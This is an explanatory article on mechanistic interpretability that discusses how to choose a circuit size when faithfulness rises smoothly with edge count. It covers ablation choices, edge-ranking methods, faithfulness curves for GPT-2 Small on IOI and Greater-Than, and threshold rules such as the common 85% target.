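# Choosing a circuit size when faithfulness rises smoothly with the number of edges

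## Circuits, faithfulness and why a size has to be chosen

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its answers. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers often study one behaviour at a time. They pick something narrow that a model does reliably, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and look for the part of the network responsible, which they call a circuit. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that implements a specific behaviour.

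A small circuit is useful because a person can study its few dozen connections and say what each one does. A circuit that includes half the network explains very little, however well it reproduces the behaviour. But larger circuits usually reproduce the behaviour better, often with no obvious point at which to stop adding connections, so anyone who reports a circuit has to choose its size.

### A transformer as a graph

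A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. These components communicate through the residual stream, which is the running sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Every component takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it.

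The input to any component is a sum of contributions, one from each component before it. Treating the components as nodes and the contributions as edges gives the computation graph, which runs from the input tokens to the logits, the raw scores a model assigns to every possible next token. The edges are a way to describe the computation. The network itself only computes the sum, but a researcher can change one contribution and leave the rest alone.

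GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual test subject. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. The number is large for 156 components because each head has three separate inputs (the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies), and researchers count an edge into each (Khadka, 2026, *MechRL*). Of these edges, 31,320 end at heads, 1,014 at MLP layers and 157 at the logits. A finer graph, with a node for every neuron or every token position, would have many more, so circuit sizes can be compared only when the graph is drawn the same way.

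Any subset of the edges is a candidate circuit, so there are $2^{32{,}491}$ candidates, too many to test one by one.

### The indirect object task

Much of the work on circuits uses the same test case, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the name that occurs twice, discard it and output the other one.

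The score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives the right name, "Mary", the higher probability, and zero when both names are equally likely. Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model gave the right name the higher probability on 99.3% of the prompts.

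### Ablation and the faithfulness score

Researchers test what a circuit can do by itself by ablating the edges outside it, which means replacing the signal on each edge with one that lacks the relevant information. The replacement often comes from a counterfactual prompt. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Nothing in the sentence now favours Mary over John, so the model rates the two about equally.

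The researcher first runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores every component's output, then runs it on the original prompt. In this second run, edges inside the circuit carry the values that earlier components have just computed, while edges outside it carry the stored counterfactual values. The circuit's score is the logit difference at the end of the second run.

Both prompts have the same grammar and setting, so an ablated edge still carries that shared information and loses only what differs between them, which here is which name came twice. The choice of counterfactual therefore does much to define the task, as *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), points out. Some researchers substitute an average or zero instead, which can change the measured score. Edges also work in chains. If every edge into a head is ablated, the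 head computes its counterfactual output, so keeping its outgoing edges has no effect.

A raw logit difference is hard to compare across tasks, so researchers rescale it:

$$F = \frac{\text{score of circuit} - \text{score with everything ablated}}{\text{score of full model} - \text{score with everything ablated}}$$

Faithfulness, F, is the fraction of the score lost under full ablation that the circuit recovers. If the full model scored 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, then F would be (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, meaning the circuit would recover 80% of the lost score. F(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps *k* edges, and the faithfulness curve plots F(k) against *k*.

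The full model scores 1 by construction, but a circuit can score higher. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Small that push the logit difference down, and a circuit without such heads can outscore the full model. In the invented case, a circuit score of 3.8 would give F = 1.1. Outperforming the model in this way would make the circuit a worse description of it. Published percentages also differ in what they divide by. Wang and colleagues report 87% for their own circuit, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, without subtracting the ablated baseline. By that method the original invented circuit would score 83%.

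### Ranking edges, then deciding how many to keep

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier studies had followed by hand. A researcher chooses a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it, then decides how finely to divide the model, and then removes as many edges as possible by repeated ablation. Automated methods take over the removal. Most of them rank the edges by importance, and then someone decides how many of the top-ranked edges to keep. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes its algorithm this way, leaving the number of edges, *k*, open and reporting results for every value.

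Activation patching ranks edges by measuring each edge's effect directly. The researcher ablates one edge, runs the model, records how much the score changes, and repeats this for every other edge. GPT-2 Small requires more than 32,000 runs, and the compute needed grows quickly with the size of the model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues tested, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each edge, it multiplies the change that ablation would make to the edge's signal by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that signal. The method assumes that the score changes linearly with the signal, so its estimates can be crude. On one task in a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27).

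Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, a variant that uses integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) between the counterfactual input and the original one. This detects edges whose gradient is near zero at the original prompt even though ablating them would change the score.

The quality of the ranking determines how good a circuit of a given size can be. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching soon passed 0.8. On subject-verb agreement, the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained no connected path, so no edges were left once the researchers removed the dead ends. A faithfulness curve therefore depends on both the model and the ranking of its edges, and choosing a circuit size means choosing a point on the curve for one fixed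 ranking.

Some methods combine the two steps. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and tests edges one by one. It permanently deletes an edge if the deletion shifts the model's predictions by less than a threshold, τ. The user sets τ instead of *k*, but a larger τ generally leaves a smaller circuit, so setting τ indirectly sets the size.

### Faithfulness against minimality

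Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit of 26 attention heads by hand. They judged it by three criteria that later work has often reused. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task. Different authors have since formalised minimality in different ways.

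The completeness criterion is needed because models can contain redundant mechanisms. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a targeted search still found sets of heads for which removing them from both the circuit and the model made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

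The same study shows that faithfulness alone does little to determine a circuit's size. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the eight backup heads and the two heads that lower the score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. The extra heads did not improve faithfulness, and the case for including them rested on completeness.

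More often, faithfulness conflicts with minimality. Each additional edge usually restores a little of the signal, so F tends to rise with *k* until it reaches 1 at the full graph. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour keeping every edge. Minimality favours removing edges, but applying it requires deciding how small a contribution must be to count as none. Wang and colleagues kept heads that accounted for as little as 1% of the logit difference, and their criterion gives no way to judge whether 1% is a lot. If any effect above zero were enough to keep an edge, a very large share of the 32,491 edges might qualify. Hanna and colleagues note that larger circuits should be more faithful, but also less localised and harder to interpret.

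A published curve gives a sense of the scale. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, took GPT-2 Small, trained it further on ordinary web text, ranked its edges for IOI with EAP-IG, and measured faithfulness at a series of widely spaced sizes. These are the smallest tested circuits to reach each level:

| Faithfulness reached | Edges kept | Share of all edges |
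|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12.3% |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49.2% |

Because the tested sizes are far apart, each entry is an upper limit, and the curve may cross the level at a somewhat smaller size. The pattern is still clear enough. About 500 edges recover 70% of the behaviour, while raising the target from 90% to 95% adds about 12,000 edges and brings the circuit to half the model. The curve also lies well above the plateau of 0.6 that Hanna and colleagues found with the same ranking method. The extra training, a counterfactual that swaps the two names, and a different way of picking edges from the scores may all contribute to this difference.

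### The Pareto frontier

A circuit with 500 edges and a faithfulness of 0.78 is not worth reporting if another has 400 edges and a faithfulness of 0.80. The Pareto frontier consists of the circuits for which no alternative has both fewer edges and higher faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, but with the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's in place of faithfulness. Strictly, the frontier covers all possible subgraphs. In practice, researchers compare only the circuits their methods have produced, which may not be on the true frontier because the top 1,000 edges of a ranking need not be the best 1,000.

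The frontier rules out the 500-edge circuit, but it doesn't determine whether to choose the 400-edge circuit or a third one with 900 edges and a faithfulness of 0.88. Nor does it determine which of the four circuits in Elimadi's table to choose, since each larger one is also more faithful.

Mueller and colleagues compared discovery methods without choosing a single circuit size. They measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and took the area under the curve. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour has to choose a size, because interpreting a circuit means finding out what each head and edge in a definite list does. The size can also affect later comparisons. When Hanna and colleagues ran circuits on tasks other than their own, the circuit for naming a word's category did moderately well on several of them, and they attributed this at least partly to its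 being much larger than the rest.

Researchers usually choose a size by applying a rule, then report the result. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent the difference between living and non-living things, ranked edges with EAP-IG, tried sizes from 30 edges upwards, and selected the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Hanna and colleagues had also aimed for 85%, and for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges, which is roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 Small. In Elimadi's measurements, the smallest tested circuit to reach 85% had 1,000 edges.

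Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that researchers refer to "the IOI circuit" as though there were only one. A ranking of GPT-2 Small's edges yields 32,491 circuits, each containing the one before it. A paper typically reports one of them, but the ranking doesn't determine which one to report.

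## Measuring the curve

Most rules for choosing a circuit size start from the faithfulness curve, whose shape depends on both the model and how researchers measure it. Elimadi measured F(k) at 16 sizes for two versions of GPT-2 Small. The standard version was trained further on ordinary web text, while the robust version was also trained to withstand small changes to its input. The curves cover IOI and Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a span of years such as "from 1732 to 17". Here, any two-digit ending above 32 is correct, and the score is the total probability of the correct endings minus that of the others.

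| Edges kept | IOI, standard | IOI, robust | Greater-Than, standard | Greater-Than, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.23 | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 16 | −0.78 | −0.76 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 32 | −1.08 | −0.89 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 64 | −0.46 | −0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
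| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For each curve, Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG, kept the top *k* by absolute score, and used one fixed set of 200 prompts.

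### Negative values, the plateau and the dips

On the IOI curves, F = 0 corresponds to a negative logit difference between the right and wrong names. Elimadi's counterfactual prompts swap the two names, so full ablation reverses the sign of the logit difference and leaves its size about the same. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5, the ablated model's is about −3.5, and a circuit that gives both names equal logits has F = 0.5. A circuit with F = 0.85 has a logit difference of 2.45, or 70% of the full model's. If the counterfactual prompts used a third name instead, the ablated model's logit difference would be about zero, and a circuit would need 85% of the full model's logit difference to reach the same F.

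On this scale, the one-edge circuit at −0.97 favours the wrong name about three times as strongly as the fully ablated model does. Elimadi thinks this is probably because edges are ranked by absolute score, which lets in edges that hurt performance on the task. An edge from one of the heads that push the logit difference down can rank high because its score is large and negative, and a very small circuit may include it without the edges that normally outweigh it. Adding the next three edges changes nothing, possibly because they don't yet connect to anything. The standard curve reaches its lowest point at 32 edges and becomes positive between 64 and 128. The Greater-Than curves don't have a trough like this.

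The standard model's IOI curve then has a long plateau. It rises by only 0.04 from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, but by 0.07 over the next 8,000. The later edges therefore add more on average than the earlier ones, which would not happen if the ranking were accurate and each edge contributed independently. One possible reason is that absolute ranking adds harmful edges along with helpful ones, so their effects partly cancel. Another is that EAP-IG scores edges one at a time, so edges that matter only as a group, such as those of a backup path, can rank low. Elimadi left signed ranking to later work, so the first explanation remains untested on this curve.

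The curves also fall in places. Between 2,000 and 4,000 edges, the robust model drops from 0.97 to 0.92 on IOI and the standard model from 0.94 to 0.87 on Greater-Than. Harmful edges could explain these dips, but so could chance, since Elimadi did not repeat the measurement on other samples of prompts and gives no error bars. The dips make "the size at which F reaches 90%" ambiguous, because the standard model's Greater-Than curve passes 90% at 256 edges, falls below it at 512, passes it again at 1,000 and falls below it again at 4,000.

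### What the ablated edges carry

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They retested several published circuits, including the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each excluded head with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The score fell when Miller and colleagues instead used values from individual prompts of this kind. It rose with the number of prompts in the average and was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first. Some combinations of reasonable choices gave scores above 100%, and others below zero.

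The type of ablation matters because it determines which information the circuit has to supply. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so that the correct circuit is known. One of their models computes the proportion of preceding characters that are the letter x. One edge in it carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit has to include the edge. The size of the correct circuit for the same model and task therefore depends on the type of ablation.

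Mismatched ablation methods have already led to a misleading result. Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery algorithms that ablate with values from other prompts, but compared their output with a circuit that was correct for zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the two ablations and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three found the correct circuit exactly.

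Researchers still use different replacements. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper that builds circuits from individual neurons, uses averages throughout. Averages do not consistently give higher or lower scores than values from other prompts. They raised the IOI circuit's score, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite on a copying task. In this task, a model sees a short sequence for the second time and has to produce the token that followed it the first time. The researchers ran ACDC on five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, the circuits had average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 when the ablated edges carried values from other prompts. With averages, accuracy was at most 0.68, and with zeros it fell to near chance in the three largest models.

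A researcher can also reverse the test by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports this test at a series of circuit sizes. Ablating the 20 top-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, although the circuits that could do the task alone were often large. Choosing a size by how much damage ablation does could therefore give a much smaller circuit than choosing it by how well the circuit performs alone.

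### Scores and averages

Faithfulness also depends on whether averaging over prompts comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose a model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and a circuit has a difference of 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues divided first and obtained substantially higher figures for the same circuit.

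An average also doesn't show how much a circuit's faithfulness varies between prompts. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference on a prompt is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting worst-case faithfulness as well as the average.

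The shape of the curve also depends on the task score. Logit difference changes with every partial loss of signal, while accuracy changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to perform a behaviour with fewer edges and measured accuracy while cutting the edges. Accuracy stayed flat for many rounds and then fell sharply. The sharp drop makes it easier to decide where to stop, but it occurs partly because accuracy doesn't reflect the earlier losses.

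### Which connections the test keeps

After selecting edges, a researcher can run only those edges or keep every outgoing connection of the components where those edges start. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these edge-level and source-level evaluation, and note that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation. This keeps connections the discovery method did not select, so it tests a larger circuit than the one reported.

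The comparison used the edges that ACDC had selected in all five experimental conditions, which varied how common the prompt's tokens were in the training data. With only those edges, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. With all outgoing connections of the same components, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. The shared edges form an incomplete circuit, so the gap may be smaller for a full one, but the circuits on a faithfulness curve are also incomplete at small *k*.

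The extra connections that remain when whole heads are kept can also lower a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested it by keeping whole heads. When Miller and colleagues kept only the specified edges, the score rose substantially, with a median well above 100% at the token positions that Wang and colleagues had named. Some of the unlisted connections had apparently been lowering the logit difference. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is specified, which here means edges.

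The number of edges also depends on how researchers choose to draw the model's graph. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 Small has 2,041 edges, while Elimadi's has 32,491, because they treat attention layers differently. Senthil Kumar draws one edge from each earlier component to a whole attention layer. Elimadi draws a separate edge to each of the three inputs of each of the layer's 12 heads, which makes 36 edges. A circuit of 1,000 edges is therefore 49% of Senthil Kumar's graph but 3% of Elimadi's.

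### Selecting edges for a fixed budget

A ranking does not fully determine the circuit at a given *k*. The top *k* edges can include many that lead nowhere, which is why Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC over EAP-IG. At equal size, ACDC's circuits for the 410-million-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.96 and EAP-IG's had 0.09. In the largest model, the figures were 0.88 and 0.02. Part of this gap may arise because the two methods score edges differently. To isolate the effect of selection, Elimadi kept the EAP-IG scores but added edges greedily so that the circuit stayed connected. This raised the area under the IOI curve.

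The curve also depends on whether edges are ranked by signed or absolute scores. An edge's score is positive if the edge helps with the task and negative if it hurts. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues uses signed scores to find circuits that perform well and absolute scores to find circuits that match the model. With signed scores, the helpful edges enter first and the harmful ones last, so the curve can rise far above 1 before it returns to 1 at the full graph. Such a curve passes an 85% threshold early, and adding a few more edges may produce a circuit that outperforms the model it is supposed to explain.

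Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three changes to the selection:

- **Bootstrapping.** They drew ten new samples from the original prompts, with replacement, and scored the edges on each. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. They kept only edges whose sign was consistent enough to pass a statistical test.
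- **A positive-negative ratio.** They reserved a fixed share of the *k* places for the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score.
- **Integer programming.** A solver looked for the set of at most *k* edges with the highest total score, on the condition that each component in the circuit had the incoming and outgoing edges it needed. The usual greedy method works backwards from the output and makes one local choice at a time.

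On GPT-2 Small's IOI validation prompts, the ratio alone cut the area between the curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1 from 0.041 to 0.022. Bootstrapping alone raised the area from 0.041 to 0.097, although the method helped when the goal was to perform the task as well as possible. Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores but not much higher faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores do not capture the edges' true importance. The effect of a set may also differ from the sum of its edges' effects, in which case even perfect scores for single edges would not identify the best set of 1,000.

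### Prompts and grid sizes

Measuring the curve on the same prompts used to rank the edges can overstate faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues report a gain that disappeared on new prompts. They used validation prompts to choose a combination of integer programming and the positive-negative ratio. For Google's language model Gemma-2 on multiple-choice questions, the curve from this combination was 15% closer to a perfect score than the greedy method's on the validation prompts, but 3% further away on the test prompts.

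Senthil Kumar used 2,000 prompts for training and ranking, another 2,000 for choosing a circuit, and 1,000 for testing the final choice. The selection rule allowed a circuit to lose at most five percentage points of accuracy. Of the 96 selected circuits, 91 still met this limit on the test prompts, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.9 points. With thousands of prompts and such a wide tolerance, choosing a circuit led to little overfitting. Elimadi used a single set of 200 prompts, so the same check isn't possible for those results.

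The wide spacing between measured sizes adds more uncertainty. Elimadi's standard model first reaches 95% on IOI somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges, unless the curve reached 95% and fell back between two smaller measured sizes. The robust model's Greater-Than curve, for example, falls from 94% at 512 edges to 89% at 1,000, and it could have reached 95% in between.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

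Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. They compared only circuits of equal size and gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 validation prompts. The behaviour score measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, even when that answer was wrong. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. They considered a pair misranked when the more faithful circuit had the lower behaviour score.

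Without using a discovery algorithm, they first took published circuits for four tasks, including a 963-edge version of the IOI circuit, and swapped some of the edges or heads for others from outside the circuit. When the ablated connections carried values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the circuit pairs, depending on the task. When they carried zeros, it misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

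Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a method that learns by optimisation which edges to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task and required circuits of the same size as the published one. The table gives the share of misranked pairs under each type of ablation and, for the first type, the average loss of behaviour in those pairs.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Average loss, in points | Averages | Zeros |
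|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Other measures of faithfulness did only slightly better. With values from other prompts, the rate across all four methods was 18.0% for the match between probabilities, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. In ten small models built to contain a known circuit, the four methods' rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

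Chance probably accounts for some of the misranking in the first column, where the average losses range from 0.87 to 1.96 points, or about one or two of the 100 test prompts. The two scores also measure different things. A slight shift in probabilities can change the top answer when the leading answers are close, while a larger shift on another prompt may not. The results for zeros are harder to explain in these ways, at least for Edge-SP, whose average loss there was 11.75 points.

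Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating the edges outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so one circuit may outscore another because it handles unusual inputs better, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and lost at least half a point of behaviour. They kept the circuits the same but restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded edges, trying up to 50 selections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on the validation prompts and again on the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of excluded edges, typically the edges into a single component.

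This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking, though 50 attempts give each pair many chances to reverse. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may contain information the circuit could not compute on its own. Their behaviour score also comes from a run with ablated edges, and a circuit can give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. The study therefore shows that a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than one that behaves more like the model, but it cannot establish which of the two is closer to the real mechanism.

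### Reading a size off the curve

A small error in faithfulness can cause a large error in circuit size. On the standard model's IOI curve, an error of 0.01 in F corresponds to about six edges in the steep stretch between 256 and 512 edges, and to about 1,750 edges between 1,000 and 8,000. A 90% threshold selects 4,000 edges from Elimadi's grid. If another way of measuring raised every value by 0.04, the threshold would select 1,000 edges, and if it lowered every value by 0.02, the threshold would select 16,000. A real change of method would not move all points equally, but Miller et al. and Bayat Makou et al. found many differences much larger than these.

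Rules based on the slope avoid some of these problems, since adding a constant to every value does not change the slope. They are still sensitive to the ranking, the selection of edges and the grid. A rule that stops when further edges add too little could stop on the plateau and miss the rise after 8,000 edges, or stop at a dip that might not appear with another sample of prompts.

Geng and colleagues compared circuits of the same size, so their error rates do not apply to comparisons between sizes. Context distortion probably affects those comparisons too. As a circuit grows, fewer connections carry replacement signals, and the components already in it receive more normal inputs. Some of the rise in F(k) may come from this change. An added edge that only restores normal conditions for a head raises the curve just as an edge that carries the right name does, and F(k) alone does not show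 which kind of edge was added.

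## Fixing a threshold, a budget or a penalty in advance

Researchers usually settle the size of a circuit by fixing one number in advance. Some set the minimum faithfulness a circuit must reach, and some set the maximum number of edges it may contain. Others set the importance score an edge needs to be kept, or the penalty a training procedure applies for each part it keeps. Fixing the number before seeing the results stops researchers from picking whichever size makes the results look best. They still need to justify the number they chose, and published papers offer little justification.

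### A faithfulness threshold

To apply a faithfulness threshold, a researcher adds edges in order of rank, measures F at several sizes and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches the target. The rule guarantees a known level of performance. It also lets the size vary with the task, so a behaviour that depends on many edges gets a large circuit.

Recent studies take the 85% threshold from Hanna and colleagues, who wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. They don't justify either target in the sentence that sets them. They tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 when nothing smaller was faithful. To compare tasks, they took the smallest circuit for each task that reached at least 85%. On IOI, their EAP-IG circuits had levelled off at about 0.6, so none met the threshold. They turned instead to circuits ranked by activation patching, or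 by a version of EAP-IG based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The threshold therefore influenced which ranking they used as well as how many edges they kept.

Later work has kept the 85% threshold but not the figure of 1–2% of edges. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Qwen 3 4B reached the threshold with 1.74% of its edges, but the other three models, including GPT-2 Small, needed between 7% and 13%. The study describes animacy as less localised than behaviours with known circuits. Elimadi treats a subgraph below 85% as partial, reproducing the behaviour too poorly to count as a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), however, give the usual target as at least 80% in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

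Raising the threshold by five points can add few edges or many, depending on where the curve flattens. On Elimadi's IOI curve for the standard model, faithfulness reaches both 80% and 85% between 512 and 1,000 edges, and linear interpolation between those measurements puts the two thresholds about 170 edges apart. Going from 85% to 90% takes roughly 3,000 more edges, because the plateau starts just above 85%.

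The same percentage can also mean very different performance, depending on how far the counterfactual prompts push the model towards the wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues list GPT-2 Small's scores on the original and counterfactual prompts, so readers can calculate how well an 85% circuit performs on each of the six tasks.

| Task | Full model | Fully ablated | Circuit at F = 0.85 | Share of the full model's score |
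|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | 3.23 | 85% |
| Word categories | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 80% |
| Greater-Than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.62 | 76% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 70% |
| Countries and capitals | 6.12 | −6.72 | 4.19 | 69% |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.27 | 30% |

In the gender-bias task, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he", and the counterfactual replaces the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever goes against the stereotype. The model then prefers the other pronoun, and much more strongly. Most of the rise in F therefore comes from undoing this reversed preference. A circuit that gives both pronouns equal logits scores 0.79, and one that just reaches the 85% threshold has less than a third of the model's original preference.

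### The first crossing and the lasting one

If a curve dips, it can reach a target, fall below it and reach it again. The first crossing is the smallest measured size at which F reaches the target. The lasting crossing is the smallest measured size from which F stays at or above the target. The two usually coincide on Elimadi's four curves, and the table gives both where they differ.

| Curve | 85% | 90% | 95% |
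|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, standard | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| IOI, robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | first 2,000, lasting 8,000 |
| Greater-Than, standard | 128 | first 256, lasting 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Greater-Than, robust | 128 | first 256, lasting 2,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi reports first crossings. At 95% on IOI, the standard model needs 16,000 edges and the robust model 2,000, an eightfold difference and the largest in the study. With lasting crossings, the standard model still needs 16,000 edges but the robust model needs 8,000, so the difference is twofold. On Greater-Than at 90%, switching to lasting crossings increases the difference. The two models tie at 256 edges on the first crossing, but on the lasting crossing the standard model needs four times as many edges as the robust one.

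The robust model's early crossing on IOI probably isn't due to chance in one training run, because all seven robust models that Elimadi trained first reached 95% at 2,000 edges. The seven differed in the strength of adversarial training and were trained on two collections of web text. But all the IOI measurements followed the same 200-prompt protocol, and only the main robust model's full curve shows what happened at larger sizes. It fell to 92% at 4,000 edges.

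First crossings tend to come too early when measurements are noisy. Suppose the true faithfulness along a plateau is 0.89 and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A single measurement reaches 0.90 about 16% of the time, but at least one of ten measurements reaches it about 82% of the time. Reusing the same prompts at every size makes the errors less independent and weakens this effect. Lasting crossings can come too late, because one low measurement at a large size can move them to a much larger size.

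The direction of the search can determine which of the two crossings is used, without anyone noticing. A procedure that starts with a small circuit and adds edges until F reaches the target stops at the first crossing, while one that starts with the full model and removes edges for as long as F stays above the target stops at the lasting one.

The first crossing is better for showing that a small circuit can be enough. If the standard model's 256-edge circuit really has a faithfulness of 0.92 on Greater-Than, the lower score of a different, 4,000-edge circuit does not change that. The 0.92 score does need a second measurement on new prompts. For a claim that one model needs more edges than another, the lasting crossing is safer because it does not depend on a single favourable size. A report has to specify which crossing it uses.

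### An edge budget

Under an edge budget, the researcher keeps a fixed number or share of the top-ranked edges and reports the resulting faithfulness. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% in their main experiments, which asked whether a language model handles all examples of a task in the same way. In GPT-2 Small, 5% would be about 1,625 edges.

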